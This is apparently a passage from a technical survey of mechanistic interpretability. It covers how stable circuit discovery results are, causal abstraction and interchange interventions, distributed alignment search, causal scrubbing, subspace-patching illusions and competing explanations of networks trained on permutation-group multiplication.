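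Another experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual comparison with random neurons for the wrong reason. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The 12 neurons carry a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, with no sign of information about any particular city.

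### Circuits for rare and common words

Circuits with different connections may still do the same work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, tests this on a copying task with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, then a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model must continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

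Two circuits from the same band shared 79.5% of their combined connections in the smallest model and 38.5% in the largest. Circuits from different bands shared 76.3% and 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore comes from repeating the search on a new sample, and very little from how common the words are.

The differences had little effect on performance. The researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for only one band. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on that band. A circuit found using one sample also performed equally well on another sample from the same band. In every model but the smallest, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions retained nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

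To check that they could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The network had to copy a symbol from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control is useful, but two mechanisms inside a real language model may be much harder to separate.

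The swaps of the model's internal state between bands are also weaker evidence than they look. IIA was at least 94% in all but the smallest model, but the researchers made the swaps at the last word and mostly in the last few layers, for example at layer 23 of 24. By then the answer is largely determined, so a swap would carry it across however the model had computed it.

How different the circuits look also depends on which connections a researcher counts as part of them. Even an incomplete circuit can seem faithful if she keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, rather than only the connections ACDC chose. In the largest model, keeping every outgoing connection raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

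### Thousands of ways to analyse the same model

Samples are only one source of variation. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises a 2025 study of variation in circuit discovery, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard. According to that summary, the scores used to choose connections differed widely between inputs, and no combination of settings recovered all the heads in the published indirect-object circuit.

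*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) varied seven choices together, including the discovery method, type of ablation, score, prompt wording and random seed, again on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would write the same explanation into the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers it mostly used and how large it was. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, which applied to 41.1% of the circuits, described a widely distributed computation in the early layers. The next most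 common, which applied to 28.5%, described a small computation in the late layers.

Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in statements about layers alone, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits were therefore more consistent than random ones, but too inconsistent for an auditor to rely on.

Fixing the choice of score reduced the disagreement most, from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the prompt wording removed less than one percentage point, and fixing the seed less than a tenth of one. The seed determined which prompts the analysis used, so fresh samples made almost no difference to these broad statements, although they made a large difference to the exact connections in the Pythia circuits.

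### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale also compared the circuits example by example and concluded that they are not interchangeable, which seems to contradict the June study.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word from earlier in the prompt | Naming the indirect object |
| What varied | Word frequency and sample | Seven choices made by the analyst |
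| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's own, above 70M parameters | 51% to 95%, rising with circuit size |
| Agreement on which examples are right | 78–93%, above 70M parameters | 60% |

Mahale's conclusion rests on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for what the two accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often the circuits would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples by chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

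The same correction changes the interpretation of the June result. Average circuit accuracy in the four larger Pythia models was between 88% and 96%. If their errors were unrelated, pairs of these circuits would agree on 79% to 92% of examples, almost exactly the range observed. The high agreement is therefore no evidence that the Pythia circuits make the same mistakes. The June study does show that they perform about equally well on one another's inputs, but two circuits can do that while failing on different examples.

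Mahale's result has its own weaknesses. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and were about 51% accurate, no better than guessing between the two names, so disagreement among them is expected. Kappa was also close to zero for larger, more accurate circuits. This is more interesting, but it is meaningful only if both circuits were tested on the same prompts. The seed decided which prompts each analysis used, and Mahale does not describe a common test set.

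Mahale also used different discovery methods, fast ones that estimate the importance of each connection from gradients. The June circuits came from ACDC, which tests connections one at a time. In the larger models of the June study, a gradient method recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC at the same circuit size. Some of the variation Mahale found may therefore come from circuits that would not count as explanations in the June study.

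The two studies are compatible, because one compares fairly accurate circuits from a single method and the other pools good and bad circuits from many. To settle the question, someone would have to collect circuits from several methods, discard those below a fixed accuracy, and run the rest on the same prompts, including many that the full model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues' work on GPT-2's errors suggests that the prompts the model gets wrong would be the most informative.

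### What "the same mechanism" could mean

The dispute also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Requiring the same connections is too strict because it would count two copies of one computation as different mechanisms, but requiring only the same outputs is too loose because it would count the two ways of adding three digits as the same mechanism.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, XOR formulas that differ only in what they call 0 and 1 are equivalent. A network with a single copy of X implements "store X" but not "make two copies of X and combine them with OR", so those two interpretations are not equivalent, even though both have perfect IIA on the network with two pathways.

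The answer still depends on the level of detail. If the only interpretation allowed is "computes XOR", every network that computes XOR implements it, and the interpretation can't distinguish between them. Sun and Toneva accept this and define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail.

Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so they offer an approximate test called Congruity, which compares two networks without first explaining either. In each round, the researcher makes a variant of each network by altering components outside its circuit. She then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where similarity means how well a linear formula converts one set of activations into the other. If s is the number of times the variant wins in n rounds, with two comparisons per round, the score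 is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Networks with the same mechanism should be about as similar to each other as to their own variants. The variant is then the closer match in half the comparisons, so s = n and the score is 1. If the variant is always the closer match, s = 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families, so the result is plausible.

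A rival explanation is that models in one family have similar activations because they share training data and design. The hand-written networks do not rule this out, since nobody trained them on text. The test also needs a circuit to show the researcher which components she can safely alter. If circuit discovery returns a different circuit each time, the score is uncertain too.

### When a set of explanations is enough

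Some scientists are content to have several explanations of the same phenomenon. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. The paper suggests that interpretability researchers could also accept several explanations if these are good enough for prediction or control.

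Whether a set of explanations is good enough depends on whether they all imply the same answer to the question at hand. In the two-pathway network, circuits {A} and {B} both predict every ordinary output, so either is enough for prediction. But disabling the behaviour requires removing both nodes, and neither circuit includes both.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running a search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select. This removes much of the noise, but it can hide redundancy. If three searches on the two-pathway network returned {A}, {A} and {B}, the majority circuit would contain only {A}. Publishing all three circuits beside the majority circuit would keep the redundancy visible.

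Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, and the leading statement about GPT-2 reached 41.1%. The rule requires analysts to declare their options, but the share depends on how many versions of each option they include. Adding three similar types of ablation, for example, would count that approach three more times. The rule would also be more convincing if it set a minimum accuracy for circuits, so that those no better than guessing could not outweigh the others.

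A researcher who cannot choose between explanations can still report what they have in common. Yavuz's results support a claim about how many of the 12 neurons it takes to change the answer "Simba", though they do not identify a particular four as its cause. If the explanations predict different results for some intervention, the researcher can also run that intervention. Physicists do not have this option when two formulations agree on every experiment.

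## Matching a symbolic algorithm to a network by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned the theory into a procedure. The researcher writes an algorithm, chooses an alignment map, and runs interchange interventions to see whether the algorithm and the network agree. The paper's introductory example is a network that adds three numbers.

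### One swap and eight possible answers

Suppose the network adds the digits a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it stores a + b at some location L. She runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on a source input, (4, 5, 7), which gives 16. She then runs the base input again with the activations at L copied from the source run.

| What L stores | Calculation after the swap | Predicted output |
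|---|---|---|
| a + b | (4 + 5) + 3 | 12 |
| b + c | 1 + (5 + 7) | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| The final answer | 4 + 5 + 7 | 16 |

An output of 12 would count against the other three possibilities. An output of 13 would be harder to interpret, because L might store a + c instead of b + c. An output of 9 could mean that L stores a alone or b alone. The source (4, 6, 8) avoids these ambiguities. Its digits exceed those of the base by 3, 4 and 5, and no two subsets of these differences have the same sum. Each of the eight possible combinations of digits at L would therefore produce a different output.

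Geiger and colleagues use the source (4, 5, 6) in their own illustration. This source gives 12 whether L stores a + b or b + c, so it could not separate the two. Their definition is stricter than the illustration, because the outputs must match for every base x and every source x′:

algorithm(x, with S taken from x′) = network(x, with L taken from x′),

where S is the variable that L is supposed to store. With 1,000 possible inputs, that is a million pairs.

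They applied the procedure to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words such as "every", "no" and "not". The algorithm compared the two sentences phrase by phrase and combined the results. A network based on BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly, and its activations partly matched this algorithm. An older type of network answered 46% correctly and did not match it at all.

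### Variables spread over several neurons

The 2021 procedure looks for each variable in its own set of neurons, but a network may mix several variables in the same neurons. Let s = a + b, and suppose a layer has two neurons,

p = 0.8s − 0.6c and q = 0.6s + 0.8c,

from which the network computes its output as 0.2p + 1.4q. This equals s + c, so the network always adds correctly. On (1, 2, 3), the activations are p = 0.6 and q = 4.2, and on (4, 5, 7) they are p = 3 and q = 11. Copying p alone from the second run into the first gives 6.48, and copying q alone gives 15.52. Neither is close to the 12 that the algorithm predicts.

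The network still encodes s as 0.8p + 0.6q, and c as 0.8q − 0.6p. To swap s, the researcher converts the activations to the coordinates s and c, replaces s = 3 with s = 9, keeps c = 3, and converts back. This gives p = 5.4 and q = 7.8, and the output is 12.

The conversion in this example is a rotation of the axes. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and other researchers introduced in 2023, finds such a rotation by training. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swapping the chosen coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs of inputs.

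Each search covers one location, so a full search repeats the training across many layers and word positions. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) first rank the locations by how closely the effects of swaps there resemble those of swaps in the algorithm. On a multiple-choice task, running DAS only at the most promising locations was about 20 times faster than a full search and nearly as accurate. They caution that a high IIA supports a match on the tested pairs but does not establish that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

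### Four algorithms for checking a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Interpretability at Scale* to compare several algorithms in Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted it to say yes if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Their version of the search, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable occupies.

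All four algorithms in the table solve the task perfectly, so ordinary inputs could not separate them.

| Algorithm | What it stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | At least 0.85 | About 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | That, and whether the price is below the upper limit | At least 0.85 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |
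| Bracket identity | The two limits as a single item | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against each limit. The two successful algorithms are compatible, because the left-boundary algorithm is a less detailed version of the one with both boundaries. The other two did worse but still scored about halfway between a random rotation and Alpaca's own accuracy.

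A low score can also result from searching in the wrong place. Apart from one control position, the search covered only the words from the price onwards, in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. If Alpaca had computed the midpoint earlier, while processing the limits, the search could have missed it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search may fail to find an alignment that exists.

The same uncertainty affects more recent work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carried digit of four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model, taken from different stages of training. Swapping the carry produced the exact predicted answer on 1 of 64 new pairs in one version and 8 of 64 in the other. The models may not store the carry in a form that a rotation can isolate at the location tested, or 1,024 training pairs may have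 been too few to find it.

### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the researcher usually gives a variable a new value and predicts how the output will change. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a related method, causal scrubbing, in 2022. Here the researcher instead replaces activations with others that should make no difference if her hypothesis is correct, and checks whether the network performs as well as before.

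In the four-node network from earlier, H1 = a + b, H2 = c and the output is H1 + H2, so the input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. If H1's effect on the output depends only on a + b, the output should stay the same when H1 is copied from any input whose first two digits add up to 3. Copying H1 from (3, 0, 8) does leave the output at 6. The rival hypothesis, that H1 stores b + c, predicts the same for any input whose last two digits add up to 5. But copying H1 from (9, 1, 4) sets H1 to 10 and the output to 13, so the rival fails.

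If a hypothesis says that a component does not matter, the researcher can copy its activation from any input. This test would reveal the flaw in the one-node circuits from the earlier two-pathway network, which looked perfect when the other node was set to zero. If only A mattered, replacing B with its value from a random input would leave the output correct, but it makes the output wrong a quarter of the time.

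The Redwood researchers tried causal scrubbing on a small language model that continues repeated phrases. The simple account of how such models work recovered well under half of the performance that random replacement destroyed. A more detailed account recovered most of it, which showed that the simple one, though plausible, had left out much of what the model was doing.

A high score is less informative, because a vague hypothesis can pass by allowing few replacements. The claim that H1 depends on a, b and c in some unspecified way allows copying only from an identical input, so it gets a perfect score without explaining how H1 uses them. The score is also an average over inputs, so improvements in the output on some inputs can hide damage on others.

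### A theorem about unrestricted maps

With DAS, the choice of alignment map matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be any invertible function instead of a rotation. They proved that some such map would then match the network to any algorithm that solves the task, with perfect IIA. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

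- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows how a map can achieve this. Suppose a researcher wants to match the network to the algorithm that computes b + c first. Because the layer's activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can work out from them that the input is (1, 2, 3). It can then calculate b + c = 5, put this in one coordinate and keep a = 1 in another. The swap replaces 5 with 12, the value of b + c for (4, 5, 7). When the map converts the coordinates back into activations, it only needs to select activations that make the network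 output 13. The map has then done the adding, so the match is little evidence of how the network adds.

This trick fails if the layer has discarded information. In the four-node network, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give H1 = 3 and H2 = 3. If we swap in the stored value from (4, 5, 7), the algorithm that stores b + c outputs 13 for the first base input and 14 for the second. No map can produce both outputs, because the two base inputs have the same activations.

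Large language models probably come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that if activations are exact real numbers, transformers with random weights almost certainly preserve the whole input at every layer. In practice, activations have limited precision, but earlier work suggests that they still preserve most of the input.

### Random language models with perfect scores

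The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks as flexible maps on two tasks.

The first task used a small network that receives four lists of numbers and must determine whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. With rotations, the algorithm that makes both comparisons fitted the first layer much better than the third. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, and it was more than 80% on a network with random weights.

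In practice, even flexible maps could not match one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first list. Its IIA stayed around 50%. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. They concluded that the map was probably too small to learn the complicated function that the theorem requires.

The second task was the indirect-object task, with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm stores whether the giver in a sentence is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. With a flexible map, models of every size reached perfect IIA before any training, when they could not do the task.

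The theorem does not imply this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task and these random models do not. The experiment therefore adds evidence that flexible maps can supply a computation the network lacks. With rotations, by contrast, IIA in the largest model rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

The test sentences in this experiment were new but reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to train the map and another to test it, they found no alignment for the random model. On the trained model, a flexible map still scored perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names, which testing on new sentences alone did not reveal.

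Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. A researcher who allows only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way, but one who allows any map can match almost any algorithm to the network. Some researchers already use flexible maps. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains invertible non-linear maps to find and change features in language models.

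### Restrictions on the map and tests on new inputs

One response is to limit the map in advance. When Sun and Toneva compare explanations across networks, they require linear maps that cannot stretch the activations. Sutter and colleagues consider this kind of restriction sensible when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. This restriction rules out maps that decode the input and do the whole calculation themselves.

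But some false matches remain possible even when only rotations are allowed. For example, a layer might have three neurons that hold a, b and c separately, and the network might then add all three in one step. Rotating the axes can make a + b one of the coordinates, up to a constant factor, and swapping that coordinate between the usual inputs gives 12. A different rotation makes b + c a coordinate in the same way, and swapping it gives 13. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100% at this layer, on every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither intermediate sum.

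The b + c swap leaves the neurons holding 1, 5.5 and 6.5, which no input of three digits could produce. Checking for such unusual activations can therefore give a warning, though the a + b swap for the same pair gives the ordinary values 4, 5 and 3. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

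Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter version of causal abstraction. Each step of the algorithm must correspond to a piece of the network's computation, so matching the effects of interventions is not enough. They leave open how often real examples would meet this standard.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. Even a complicated map gives the researcher control over the network, because it specifies which change to make for each change in the algorithm. But they deny that every algorithm implemented in this minimal sense is a good explanation.

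They argue that people rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether those two answers agree. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. An explanation that worked only for the original pictures would miss the ability that made her success interesting. Similarly, an alignment map that relies on how the network itself handles information is more likely to work on new inputs than one built for the inputs already tested.

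Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks, and they offer no single rule for choosing maps. Rotations have some justification, because later layers can easily read information stored this way. They also cite 2025 work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

The experiment with new names supports their emphasis on generalisation, since it separated the trained model from the random one. It does not show that new inputs can separate two algorithms in the same trained model, because Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm on the indirect-object task. A stronger test would train flexible maps for several algorithms on one set of names and compare the algorithms on another. If a false algorithm still scored perfectly, testing on new names would not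 be enough to resolve the dilemma. Such a test matters because the exhaustive searches of small networks showed that several algorithms can reach perfect IIA even without flexible maps.

### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a linear swap can also mislead by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Researchers often use DAS to find a single direction in a layer and then copy only the part of the activations that lies along it. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the network stores the variable there, when the swap may instead have changed the output through this other pathway.

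The illusion combines two directions. A "disconnected" direction has different values on the two prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the network. A "dormant" direction could change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

Suppose prompt A has the activations (1, 0) and prompt B has (−1, 0), where the first number is the disconnected value and the second is the dormant one. The researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two prompts differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to B's activations and produces (0, 1). The dormant value is 0 on both prompts, but the patch raises it to 1, which changes the output. Copying either number separately from A into B would not have changed the output.

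In the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction of this kind in one of GPT-2's MLP layers. It seemed to encode where the names were in the sentence, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed very little to the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common, because the hidden part of an MLP layer has many directions that have no effect on the rest of the network.

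They found a similar effect in factual recall. Editing a model's weights can change its output about a fact, such as the location of a landmark, even if those weights did not store the fact. The edit may work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that does represent the names' positions. It lies in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. They supported this finding with further experiments on how the model uses the direction. They do not reject patching along directions altogether, but recommend evidence from such experiments in addition to the effect on the output.

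In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the original paper with advancing the field.

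The four-node network illustrates the objection to the definition. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1) both give H1 + H2 = 6, so the direction H1 + H2 is dormant for this pair. H1 − H2 changes from 0 to 4, but the output does not depend on it, so this direction is disconnected. H1 is an equal mixture of the two directions. Copying H1 from the second input into the first changes the output from 6 to 8. This meets the conditions for an illusion, even though H1 stores a + b by design.

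However, H1 + H2 is dormant only because the two inputs have the same total. Across all inputs, it varies from 0 to 27. A direction that stays constant on every prompt in a task and changes only under patching is much more suspicious. Researchers can check for such a direction by recording activations during ordinary runs on many prompts. This check would clear H1 and still detect the illusion in the example with prompts A and B, if the dormant value were also 0 on all the other prompts.

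### Finding the inputs on which an algorithm fits

An IIA of 78% might mean that an algorithm is nearly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and badly wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for telling these cases apart:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose an algorithm and an alignment, for example with DAS.
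3. Swap activations between pairs of inputs in both directions. Link two inputs if both swaps give the output that the algorithm predicts, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and test the alignment on the groups it predicts.

The fourth step is necessary because the method selects groups for their high agreement, so their scores on the original inputs will look good even if the grouping is partly accidental.

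Li and colleagues first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are simple comparisons between symbols. They started with the crude hypothesis that the network stores only the final answer. At one location, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78. The method then split the inputs into two groups by whether "P and Q" was true. Swaps within each group nearly always worked, but swaps between groups often failed.

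The location seems to store R, not the final answer. Copying R has the same effect as copying the answer when "P and Q" has the same value in both inputs. When the values differ, the effects match only if R is true in the source. If P, Q and R are independent and each is true half the time, "P and Q" differs in 37.5% of pairs, and half of those swaps fail. The expected IIA is therefore about 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured.

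The method improved the explanation as well as finding its errors. The split suggested adding "P and Q" to the algorithm as a separate variable. Li and colleagues repeated the process on this variable and identified P as one of its parts. They concluded that the network computes "(P and Q) or R" rather than the logically equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

They also applied the grouping method to Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt described ten people, each filling a container with a drink, followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses that person's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last. It failed for the six in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2025, with inputs built to separate three hypotheses. The grouping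 method recovered it without being set up to look for position.

A simple rule based on position picked out new inputs on which the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90%. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features picked out inputs with an IIA of 98%. The model's activations therefore contain information beyond position about when the hypothesis will work.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the task and the alignment the researcher starts with. They tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable, and large groups may be harder to find when several variables interact.

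A high score within a group also needs a comparison, as Li and colleagues' experiment on languages shows. They looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that stores the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent and time zone. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but the method found English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace preserves coarse information about a few major languages.

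The scores within those groups are weak evidence for that conclusion. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as English, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. Running the same test with a random subspace would show how much of the 98% depends on the alignment. The logic task has the same problem in the group where "P and Q" is true, because the answer is then true whatever R is. In the group where "P and Q" is false, the answer depends on R, so a successful swap often has to change it.

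## Three explanations of networks that learn group multiplication

In 2023 and 2024, three research teams trained nearly identical small networks on the same mathematical task, and each gave a different explanation of how they worked. Given two shuffles of five cards, performed one after the other, the network must name the single shuffle that has the same effect. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all.

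Mathematicians call the shuffles permutations, and the full set of 120 is S5. The network has one hidden layer. For permutations x and y, hidden neuron i looks up a number for each, adds the two, and replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. Each possible answer z then gets the score

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU[ lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) ],

where lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ are learned tables with one number per permutation. The network's answer is the z with the highest score. After long training it is right almost every time, even on pairs it never saw in training. Anyone can read the tables, but the teams disagreed about why these numbers give the right answer.

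### The symmetries of a triangle

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries. It can stay as it is, turn by 120° or 240°, or flip about any of three axes. Doing one symmetry and then another always has the same effect as one of the six, each symmetry can be undone by one of the six, and the way a series of steps is bracketed doesn't change the result. A set with these properties is a group. Here xy means "do y, then x", and x⁻¹ is the symmetry that undoes x.

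Staying put and the flip that keeps corner 1 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Of the other four symmetries, two move corner 1 to position 2 and two move it to position 3. These three pairs are the subgroup's cosets. Sorting the symmetries by which corner arrives at a given position also produces cosets.

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. The obvious representation for the triangle uses the 2×2 matrices that rotate or reflect the plane. A simpler one, the sign representation, assigns 1 to staying put and to the turns, and −1 to the flips. Both are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the 2×2 matrices, it is 2 for staying put, −1 for a turn and 0 for a flip.

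### Multiplication of matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with the matrices of a representation ρ:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(xy).
3. For each possible answer z, it computes the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹).

If z is the right answer, the product in the third step is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For the triangle, the right answer would score 2, three wrong answers would score 0, and the other two −1.

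In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the sign representation of S5 and the four-dimensional standard representation together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The lookup tables for x and y consisted almost entirely of entries from the same two representations. The matrices ρ(xy) could also be recovered from the hidden activations with almost no error. When the researchers removed the standard representation's ρ(xy) from the activations, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that guessing would give. Removing the parts that depended on x or y alone made no difference.

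The second step is the weak point. Each neuron can only add two numbers and apply ReLU, and Chughtai and colleagues showed how this multiplies matrices in the one-dimensional case but not in higher dimensions. In the neurons that used the standard representation, ρ(xy) accounted for just 11.3% of the variation in activity.

### Membership of cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same networks and noticed that nearly every neuron's lookup tables contained only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

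For the triangle, such a neuron could test whether xy moves corner 1 to position 3. Let v be 1, 0 and −1 for positions 1, 2 and 3. The neuron's table for y gives −v for the position to which y moves corner 1. Its table for x gives v for the position from which x moves a corner to position 3. If these positions are the same, the numbers cancel and xy moves corner 1 to position 3. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The neuron responds to positive sums, and a partner with the signs reversed responds to negative ones. A response from either rules out the coset of answers that move corner 1 to position 3, so it lowers all their scores. Enough neurons of this kind can rule out every wrong answer.

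Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. Removing every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%. They found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the sign representation, where matrix multiplication is just multiplying 1s and −1s. Neurons that tested the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero between neurons for different subgroups of the same type, which often share a representation, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect this difference.

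The network's scores cannot show whether it counts cosets or computes traces, because the two methods give nearly the same scores. For the triangle, counting cosets amounts to counting the corners that xy and z move to the same position. The count is three if z equals xy, one if z differs from xy by a flip, and zero if it differs by a turn. The count is always the trace plus one, and adding one to every score does not change the answer. Stander and colleagues prove a related result for other groups of permutations.

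### Vectors that a representation permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. Their explanation uses a finite set B of vectors that the representation permutes. For the triangle, B could be the three arrows from the centre to the corners, since every symmetry moves each arrow onto one of the three. For the standard representation of S5, B is five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions.

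The network has a neuron for each ordered pair of arrows (b, b′), and all these neurons share one fixed vector a. The neuron's activation is ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′], and its output weight for answer z is −b·ρ(z)b′. Adding up all the neurons and relabelling the arrows gives

score(z) = − Σ over b, b′ in B of [ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ ] × ReLU[ a·(b − b′) ].

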